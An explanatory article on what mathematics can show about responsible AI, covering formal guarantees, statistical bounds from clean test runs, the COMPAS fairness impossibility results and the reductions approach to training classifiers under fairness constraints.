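# The mathematics behind responsible AI: what formal tools can show about fairness, robustness and accountability

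## What a mathematical guarantee is, and what a responsible-AI claim asks of it

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI systems so that they treat people fairly, keep working when conditions change, and have someone answerable for their results. Companies, auditors and regulators claim that particular systems meet these goals. Most of these claims rest on policies, paperwork and ordinary testing, but some rest on mathematics: a theorem about a model's behaviour, an optimisation method, a statistical bound or a cryptographic proof.

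A mathematical guarantee is a proved statement that a precise property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. The claim that a system is fair is usually broader than the property proved, and the assumptions are often about the world, so they can't be checked by proof. Two people can therefore agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether the system is fair.

### A classifier and its rates

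Much of the mathematics concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. For example, a lender's model might give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores at or above a threshold, say 0.7. To check the model, the lender runs it on the records of 200 past borrowers, which show who repaid. Groups A and B are protected groups, meaning that the people in each share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that anti-discrimination law covers. The figures are invented.

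| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 60 | 45 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 20 | 15 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 5 | 10 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 15 | 30 |
| Base rate (repaid, out of all) | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate (approved, out of all) | 65% | 55% |
| True positive rate (approved, out of those who repaid) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate (approved, out of those who defaulted) | 25% | 25% |
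| Precision (repaid, out of those approved) | 92% | 82% |

The base rate depends only on the applicants, while the other rates also depend on the threshold. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.8, the selection rate and the true and false positive rates fall or stay the same, and precision usually rises.

Whether this model is fair depends on the criterion. It satisfies equalised odds exactly, since each group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. It fails demographic parity, which requires the same selection rate in each group, and predictive parity, which requires the same precision. The lender could cite a true number from the table to defend the model, and a refused applicant from group B could cite another to challenge it. Criteria like these can conflict in ways that no retraining can remove, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score showed.

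### What the policy words mean

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It covers fairness, robustness and accountability but gives no metric for any of them. It lists fairness among the values that people who build and run AI should respect, along with non-discrimination, dignity and social justice. It describes robust systems as ones that "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Accountability means that the people involved answer for the system's proper functioning and can trace its datasets, processes and decisions.

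The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more detail but no formula. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes robustness as maintaining performance across varied circumstances, including uses not anticipated at first. On fairness, it warns that perceptions differ between cultures and applications, and that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still shut out people with disabilities. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. The wording may change. According to the parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a White House plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, and a revision is in progress.

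A proof needs a statement that is either true or false of a specified mathematical object, so nobody can prove that a system "functions appropriately". A formal property is a statement of this kind that stands in for the everyday claim. For "fair", it might be that the two groups' true positive rates differ by at most five percentage points. For "robust", it might be that no change of 2% or less in any pixel alters the label of a given photograph.

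Accountability is harder to formalise than fairness or robustness. In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing describes it as the question of who or what is responsible for an outcome, and no property of a function can settle that. Cryptographers can formalise part of it, for instance that the decision in a customer's letter came from the same model that the bank had registered with its auditor. Wing accepts that verification covers only what people can formalise, and that some desired properties may never be formalised.

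Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of substitution. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow their distinction between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and its operationalisation, which is what someone actually measures. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures "employee quality" by past salary, and so carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into every score. Fairness is harder to measure than employee quality because people disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness formulas look technical but are mostly about values, and that the parties should treat them that way. The loan table supports this view. Equalised odds addresses a creditworthy applicant's fear of being refused for belonging to the wrong group, while predictive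 parity addresses the wish for an approval to mean the same thing in both groups, and the arithmetic doesn't show which concern matters more.

### From the claim to the system in use

Traditional formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, writes its task as M ⊨ P: the model M satisfies the property P. For machine learning, Wing adds a term for data, D, M ⊨ P, because a trained model has to work on inputs that nobody has seen yet, and any proof must assume something about them. Those symbols cover the middle of a longer chain. For the lender it would run like this:

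1. The claim: "our model does not discriminate between groups A and B."
2. The formal property: true and false positive rates each differ by at most five percentage points.
3. The model and data that the property refers to: one version of the scoring model, a threshold of 0.7, and a population of applicants like those in the old file.
4. The proof or estimate: the rates in the table, with a margin for sampling error.
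5. The system in use: the branch software that calls the model, the staff who can override it, and next year's applicants.

The lender's chain of reasoning is already weak at the estimate. The file holds only 80 repayers in group A and 60 in group B, so the 95% margin of error on the difference between their true positive rates is about 14 percentage points either way. With a margin that wide, the two rates can be exactly equal in the table without establishing that the actual difference is within five points.

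A chain can also fail when the proof is correct. Human Rights Watch reported a case, which Jacobs and Wallach retell, from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a rolling one-month period, which started when the person submitted the claim. Someone with a monthly wage of £1,000 might get paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. Both payments could fall within one period, and the system would then set the May benefit as if the person earned £2,000 a month. Suppose engineers had proved that, for every possible payment history, the software correctly adds up all wages within the period. The theorem would be true of the running code, but the claim that the benefit follows the claimant's monthly income would still be false for this person. Wages received within the period are a poor measure of monthly income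 when paydays shift, and no further work on the proof would have revealed this.

Engineers who verify software know this gap well, and it matters more now that language models write formal specifications. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a machine-checked proof of something narrower than the request passes every check but is worthless. Their tool has one model translate the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judge whether the two match. To measure the problem, they assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) treats the gap as the probability that an accepted product satisfies the formal version but not the real requirement, and traces it to ordinary causes such as ambiguous regulations and a mistyped threshold. A proof can sometimes close the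 gap when the requirement is already formal, as with a data schema, but a requirement that a system be "fair" is far less formal than that.

A property proved of a model may not hold for the system in use. In the online-banking case study *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), an AI assistant generated code from a specification with proved properties. Nobody proved that the code followed the specification, and the runtime checks could catch a violation only on paths the program took. Even if the software matches the analysed model, the applicants may differ from those in the old file. This difference between the data used to establish a property and the data met in use is called distribution shift. Suppose a large employer closes in the town where most of group B live. People with high scores begin to default, and group B's false positive rate climbs, although the model, the threshold and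 last year's calculation have not changed.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Guarantees differ most usefully in what they assume.

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a specified set. In the simplest case for robustness, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), where f is the classifier and the perturbation set S(x) contains the permitted variants of the input x. A certificate is such a guarantee computed for a particular model or input. The guarantee requires no assumption about how likely any input is, but it covers real inputs only if they fall inside the set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop on the subject, describes these guarantees as strong but hard to obtain for large systems. It also criticizes vision researchers for often restricting themselves to small numerical changes to an image, when a camera on the road also has to work in rain and fog.

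Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of failure on an input x drawn from some distribution D, Pr(f fails on x) ≤ ε, rather than covering every input. Because a tester sees only a sample from D, they usually also include a probability that the bound itself is wrong. Such guarantees suit complex systems in uncertain surroundings, and the workshop report describes them as the more feasible route. However, a low average failure rate can hide rare disasters, and the guarantee depends on D being the distribution that the system will actually face.

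A guarantee of optimality is a proof that training has found the best model of a given type. Most training methods are heuristics, which stop at a good model without proving that no better one exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact methods, which do provide that proof. A typical result is that no linear model using at most ten features has a lower error score on the training data than the one found. The solver computes a limit on how good any model in a whole family of candidates could be, and discards the family if that limit is worse than a model it has already found. Such problems are hard in general, but Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware together have made solvers for one central class of them between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. If the problem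 includes a fairness constraint, the proof shows that no model of that type could satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors on those data. The proof assumes that the data and the measure of error were the right ones, and the best model available may still be a bad one.

Cryptographic guarantees concern the record of a computation. A bank could use a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, to convince a regulator that a score came from a model it had locked in earlier, without showing anyone the model. The central property is soundness, which here means that a cheat has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Soundness typically rests on the assumption that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a feasible time. The proof does not establish whether the score was fair.

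### What a run of clean tests supports

The simplest probabilistic guarantee is worth deriving in full, since testers reach for it whenever a system passes everything. Suppose that each test fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance of passing one is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. Larger values of p make a clean run less likely. Find the value at which a clean run would happen just 5% of the time:

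(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is a 95% confidence bound, a limit computed from a sample that is wrong with at most a stated probability. If the true failure rate lies above it, a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. So a tester who reports this limit after every clean run will make a false report at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. (That is a statement about the method. It does not give a 95% probability that this particular system is below the limit, which would require some prior view of how likely good and bad systems are.)

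For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and so 0.05^(1/n) is about 1 − 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1% (the exact formula gives 0.99%). After only 30 such tests, the exact formula gives 9.5%.

Medicine has used this for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs applies the "rule of 3" to side effects that never appeared in a trial. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) use the formula to work out how many patients a trial needs. Up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer irreversible hearing loss. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing,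 the researchers can state with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to control policies that a machine learns by trial and error, where about 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench, a public collection of 520 prompts meant to provoke them, the result supports the claim that its harm rate is below 0.57%. This is informative about common failures but close to useless for rare ones, because a model that does harm once in a thousand prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to under 5% takes roughly 3,000 prompts, or roughly 30,000 for a model that does harm once in ten thousand.

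These numbers are valid only if the tests are independent, and often they aren't, because test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Three hundred tests then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to over 3%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Reusing tests is worse, because a developer who patches each failure and reruns the same 300 tests until they all pass has learned only that the system passes those 300.

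The tester also has to decide what population the tests are meant to represent. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen.

A wider margin doesn't help if the tests come from the wrong population. Kaur argues this with two distributions, Q for the tests and P for inputs in use. Suppose the system fails on inputs from one region and nowhere else, and that this region has almost no probability under Q and almost all of it under P. The tests will nearly always find no failures, and the system will fail nearly every time in use. Without some assumption that links P to Q, passing every test puts no limit on failures in deployment. Real test sets also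 differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries were mostly everyday requests, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

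## COMPAS and the fairness criteria that cannot all hold

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Officials in the United States use such scores in decisions about bail, parole and, in some states, sentencing. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the scores were equally predictive for black and white defendants. Both sides used the same records, and each cited accurate figures. Within months, researchers proved that no score could satisfy both sides' criteria unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

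### One set of records, two verdicts

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people with pretrial scores, since the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

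COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its error rates cover the 7,214 people with two full years of records, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white. In the table, "flagged" means scored medium or high.

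| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (p) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (flagged, out of all) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

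A positive prediction helped a loan applicant, but here it counts against the defendant. A false positive is someone who was flagged and did not reoffend. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who were not flagged, is one minus the true positive rate. Positive predictive value is another name for precision.

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a medium or high score as white defendants who did not. White reoffenders were far more likely than black reoffenders to have a low score. Counting only high scores as positive lowers the false positive rates to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increases the ratio between them. ProPublica also fitted a regression that adjusted for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, and found that black defendants were still 45% more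 likely to get a medium or high score.

Northpointe's case rests on the last row. A flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whether black or white, and the gap of four percentage points is just within the 95% margin of sampling error. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe's defence is weaker for low scores. Among defendants who were not flagged, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, a gap too large to put down to chance. But that gap doesn't support ProPublica's case either, because it means that a low score understated the risk of black defendants relative to white ones.

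### The criteria in symbols

Let Y = 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not. S is the score, and Ŷ = 1 if it is above the cutoff. A is the person's group, here b or w, and P(X | Z) is the share of people with property X among those with property Z. The three criteria from the loan example, together with a fourth, calibration, are then:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w).
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = w), for both y = 0 (false positive rates) and y = 1 (true positive rates).
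- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = w).
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = w), for every score s.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although the two criteria look alike. If the flagged members of one group mostly score 9 or 10 and those of the other mostly score 5 or 6, a larger share of the first group's flagged members will reoffend, even though each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

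In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova tested COMPAS against these criteria on ProPublica's data. She found it approximately calibrated by race. It also satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and at higher ones, but failed equalised odds across the whole range of cutoffs. She set demographic parity aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

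### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova then showed that this pattern was not a coincidence. The argument starts with one group of n people with base rate p, and any method of flagging some of them.

1. Of the np people who reoffend, the method flags a share 1 − FNR. The number of true positives is TP = np(1 − FNR).
2. Of the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend, it flags a share FPR. The number of false positives is FP = n(1 − p)FPR.
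3. By definition PPV = TP/(TP + FP), so 1 − PPV = FP/(TP + FP). Dividing the second expression by the first gives FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Substituting from steps 1 and 2, and cancelling n, gives (1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.
5. Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds however the method works and whatever data it uses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do, unless nobody is wrongly flagged.

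For example, suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 1,500 people reoffend and the method flags 975 of them. For those 975 to make up 60% of everyone flagged, the method must also flag 650 of the 1,500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, it flags 780 of the 1,200 people who reoffend and must also flag 520 of the 1,800 who don't, a false positive rate of 29%.

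The identity also shows that most, but not all, of the COMPAS gap followed from predictive parity and the base rates. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The factor p/(1 − p) was 1.63 times as large for black defendants, so with equal PPV and equal FNR the ratio would still have been 1.63. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which its slightly higher PPV for black defendants partly offset.

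Chouldechova considers which criterion to relax. Holding PPV at 59% for both groups while lowering the black false positive rate to the white level would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%, against 48% for white defendants. She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity. On ProPublica's figures, giving black defendants the same two error rates as white defendants would mean a PPV of 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

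### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is stricter than the definition above, which requires only that the groups match.
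- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in each group.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The idea of the proof takes a few lines. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The average over the whole group is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this equal to p, because each score matches the share of reoffenders among the people who have it. So

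(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require the same x and the same y in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1. Then x = 0, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the conditions are compatible, though perhaps only in a useless way, such as giving everyone the base rate as their score.

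The result holds however the scores are produced, whether by an algorithm, a formula or a panel of judges. Anyone who assigns risk scores to groups with different base rates must choose which criterion to violate. The result doesn't show which choice is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one.

### How near the criteria can come

Few people would object if the groups differed by half a percentage point, so Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version of their result for approximate equality. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or reoffenders in each group have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε). Their proof gives f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

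At a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in Broward County differ by 0.12, so a score that met the conditions to within 1% would need to give reoffenders an average score of almost 0.9. COMPAS is far less accurate than that. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risk correctly only about 64% of the time. At a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem rules out no scores for groups with base rates this close, though that doesn't prove that a useful one exists within the tolerance.

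Under Chouldechova's identity, if PPV were 64% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and both groups had the white false negative rate, the false positive rates would be 31% and 23%, compared with the actual 45% and 23%. If PPV differed by about 11 points, the false positive and false negative rates could each be equal across the two groups. Whether any real score can reach these combinations depends on how well the available data predict reoffending, which the identity doesn't include.

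In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues used integer programming to search for the best compromise between demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Pleiss and colleagues relaxed equalised odds so that it could hold alongside calibration in more situations, but they found the resulting models to be of limited use.

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) asked which of seven fairness criteria for yes-or-no predictions can hold exactly at the same time. Each criterion requires one measure to be equal across groups: selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, PPV, overall accuracy, the ratio of false negatives to false positives, or the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who reoffend. They count a combination as possible if it allows a range of results over a range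 of different base rates.

Any two of the seven criteria can hold together, but only five of the 35 combinations of three can, and no combination of four can. This leaves twelve maximal combinations, five triples and seven pairs, to which none of the remaining criteria can be added.

Some of these triples are less attractive than they sound. One of the five combines demographic parity with equal true and false positive rates. A group's selection rate is FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where TPR is the true positive rate. If the base rates differ but the error rates match, the selection rates can be equal only when TPR = FPR, so the classifier flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate and is no better than chance. Another triple requires equal true positive rates, equal PPV and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, but the third criterion follows from the first two.

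For COMPAS, Defrance and De Bie consider equal false positive rates and equal PPV the most relevant pair of criteria, because a false positive is the worst outcome for a defendant. But with base rates like those in Broward County, satisfying both would make the score much more accurate for one group than for the other. They regard the choice of criteria as an ethical decision, in which performance can only rule out some of the options.

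### Whether error rates measure discrimination

A different response is that violating equalised odds matters little, because error rates are a poor measure of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the decision to detain. Suppose that detaining someone does social harm c and that preventing a crime has benefit b. Detaining a defendant whose probability of reoffending is r is then worthwhile when rb ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b. A judge who applies this threshold to everyone treats people of equal risk equally. On this view, discrimination means using a different threshold for one group.

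Error rates can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Suppose every defendant has a risk of either 10% or 60%, and a judge who knows each person's risk exactly detains everyone at 60%. One group has 50 people at each level. She detains 20 of its 65 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 31%. Another group has 80 people at 10% and 20 at 60%. She detains 8 of its 80 non-reoffenders, or 10%. The rates differ only because the first group has more high-risk members. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, which arises because error rates average over everybody, while discrimination concerns the people near the threshold.

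Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates in such cases can hurt both groups. They estimated each Broward defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence, and assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which puts the threshold for detention at 25%. Under that assumption, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain black defendants above 31% and white defendants above 17%. (The paper prints the two figures the other way round, which contradicts its account of who would lose.) Some white defendants would go to jail at risk levels at which black defendants went free. Black communities would suffer more violent crime, to the extent that offenders live near their victims.

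Equal false positive rates can even come from worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel grouped low-risk and high-risk black defendants together and gave them their average score, so fewer black defendants exceeded the threshold. The false positive rates became equal once the scores for black defendants were barely better than random.

The same paper criticises calibration, the criterion that defenders of COMPAS relied on. Suppose a bank wants to refuse black applicants, who mostly live in postcodes with high default rates. It can score everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy black applicants. COMPAS itself is not calibrated by sex. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time and men with the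 same score more than 60% of the time, so a judge who relied on the score would be too harsh on women.

The threshold argument assumes that detention and crime do the same harm whoever is involved. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds might be justified if detention did more social harm in one group. The argument also assumes that a decision is fair if it meets the decision-maker's standard, which a critic of COMPAS need not accept. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a penalty t₁ and everyone else a smaller penalty t₀. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for black defendants exceeds that for white defendants by (t₁ − t₀) × (FPR_b − FPR_w). If flagged defendants got twelve months in jail and the others got none, ProPublica's rates would give a difference of about two and a half months. The use of a single threshold explains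 how this difference arises but doesn't show that it is acceptable.

### Arrests are not offences

Every figure so far depends on the outcome Y, but nobody observed whether these defendants reoffended. ProPublica's records show only whether the police arrested them again. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people whom the data count as non-reoffenders may have committed crimes without being caught.

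This would matter less if the police caught reoffenders in each group equally often. Suppose instead that they arrest 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. A score of 0.4 that is perfectly calibrated to arrests then corresponds to a reoffending rate of 50% in the first group and 80% in the second. An auditor with only arrest data would find no fault with the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias, and consider it most serious for minor crimes such as low-level drug use, for which black and white offenders are arrested at different rates.

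Label bias could also undermine the premise of the impossibility results, which apply only when base rates differ. The recorded rates in Broward County were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If black reoffenders were 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as white ones, the true rates would be equal, and the criteria would no longer have to conflict when applied to real offending. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Researchers think that arrests for violent crime are less distorted, yet the gap in those arrests is proportionally larger, at 21% of black defendants and 12% of white ones. But the size of the distortion is an empirical question that further work on the scores cannot answer.

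### What the choice depends on

The right criterion depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova contrasts penalties with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal courts use to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. A high score there may bring help, so the people with most reason to complain are those wrongly rated as low risk. The false negative rate may therefore matter much more to someone who needs a place on a treatment programme than to a defendant seeking bail.

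A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a much revised version of the earlier paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) cite the bill as a sign that these criteria have spread well beyond universities. They argue that their objections apply to approximate as well as exact limits on error rates, and that policymakers should weigh the consequences of each decision rule directly. A draft European standard on bias acknowledges the trade-off between criteria. Developers can already enforce a chosen criterion during training.

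Base rates can change. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues that collective efforts to remove the inequalities behind these decisions could make fairness feasible over time. This would bring the groups' base rates closer together, and the criteria are compatible when base rates are equal. But it requires changes in housing, schooling and policing, and in the meantime courts deciding on bail must still choose between the criteria.

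## Training a classifier under fairness constraints

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can build it into a model's training by adding a fairness constraint, a limit on how much the groups may differ under that criterion. The goal of training is then to find the model with the lowest error within that limit. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with almost any learning algorithm and proved bounds on the resulting model's error and unfairness. Their method is part of Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that started at Microsoft.

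### What a constraint costs

How much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy depends heavily on the criterion. Suppose 100 people from each of groups A and B apply for a job. Fifty of group A and 20 of group B are qualified, and the model ranks every qualified applicant above every unqualified one. Without a constraint, it selects the 70 qualified applicants and makes no errors.

Demographic parity requires the employer to select the same number, k, from each group. If k is between 20 and 50, the employer rejects 50 − k qualified people from group A and selects k − 20 unqualified people from group B. The total is

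(50 − k) + (k − 20) = 30

errors in 200 decisions, whatever k is. The choice of k determines only who the errors concern. At k = 20 the employer turns away 30 qualified members of group A, and at k = 50 it hires 30 unqualified members of group B. Outside this range the total is higher, for example 50 errors at k = 10.

Requiring equal true positive rates adds no errors, because the model already selects every qualified applicant in both groups. Requiring equalised odds adds none either, since the model selects nobody unqualified. The 30 errors under demographic parity come from the difference in base rates, so a better model couldn't avoid them. But an employer who thinks the records understate how many members of group B are qualified might not count all 30 as errors.

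### From limits to prices

Let h(X) = 1 if the classifier h selects a person with features X, and Y = 1 if that person is qualified. With demographic parity as the criterion, the task is to minimise

err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a.

Each limit applies to the difference between one group and everyone, so two groups can differ by up to 2ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, gives the same factor of two for another toolkit's version of the algorithm. A developer who wants a gap of at most ten percentage points between groups would therefore set ε to 0.05.

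Agarwal and colleagues write fairness constraints on a classifier h as Mμ(h) ≤ c. The vector μ(h) lists averages such as each group's selection rate, the matrix M specifies which ones to compare, and c contains the tolerances. Equalised odds fits this form, but predictive parity and calibration don't. Predictive parity compares averages over the people the classifier selects, and that set changes with the classifier. The method therefore can't enforce predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

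The algorithm produces a randomised classifier Q, a weighted collection of classifiers from which it draws one at random for each decision. Q's error and selection rates are weighted averages of those of its members, which makes the problem linear in the weights. The limits can then become prices. Let γ_k(Q) be the group difference that constraint k limits, c_k the limit, and λ_k ≥ 0 a price for each unit of excess. The Lagrangian adds these charges to the error:

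L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ_k λ_k (γ_k(Q) − c_k).

If Q violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier can make L arbitrarily large. No choice of nonnegative multipliers can raise L above err(Q) if Q satisfies every constraint. The Q that minimizes the maximum of L over these multipliers is therefore the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints.

### A game between a learner and a price-setter

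Agarwal and colleagues find this Q by simulating a game between two players. One picks classifiers to make L small, and the other picks Lagrange multipliers, whose sum is at most B, to make L large.

1. The price-setter announces the prices, which start out equal.
2. The learner finds the single classifier with the lowest L at those prices. Every error still costs 1. Under demographic parity, selecting anyone from group a also costs λ_a/p_a − Σλ, where λ_a is the net price for that group, p_a is its share of the data and the sum runs over all groups. This extra cost can be negative, which encourages the learner to select more of a group. Any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each training example can take on this task.
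3. The price-setter raises the price of each constraint that the new classifier violates and lowers the others, by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the violation.
4. The algorithm averages all the classifiers and all the prices so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average.

In the job example the groups are the same size, so the penalties reduce to one number δ, which is added to the loss for selecting anyone from group A and subtracted from the loss for selecting anyone from group B. Suppose that ε is 0 and the classifier can use group membership. While δ is below 1, selecting a qualified member of group A (loss δ) is still better than rejecting one (loss 1), and selecting an unqualified member of group B (loss 1 − δ) is still worse than rejecting one (loss 0). The learner selects the 70 qualified applicants, which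 leaves a gap of 30 points in group A's favour, so δ rises. When δ exceeds 1, both comparisons reverse. The learner rejects all of group A and selects all of group B, which produces 130 errors and a gap of 100 points in group B's favour, so δ falls.

The multiplier stays near 1, and the learner alternates between the two classifiers. The average selection rates match when the accurate classifier's weight w satisfies 30w = 100(1 − w), so w = 10/13. The mixture makes 3/13 × 130 = 30 errors on average, the same minimum as in the direct calculation. A multiplier of 1 means that narrowing the gap by one percentage point adds one error.

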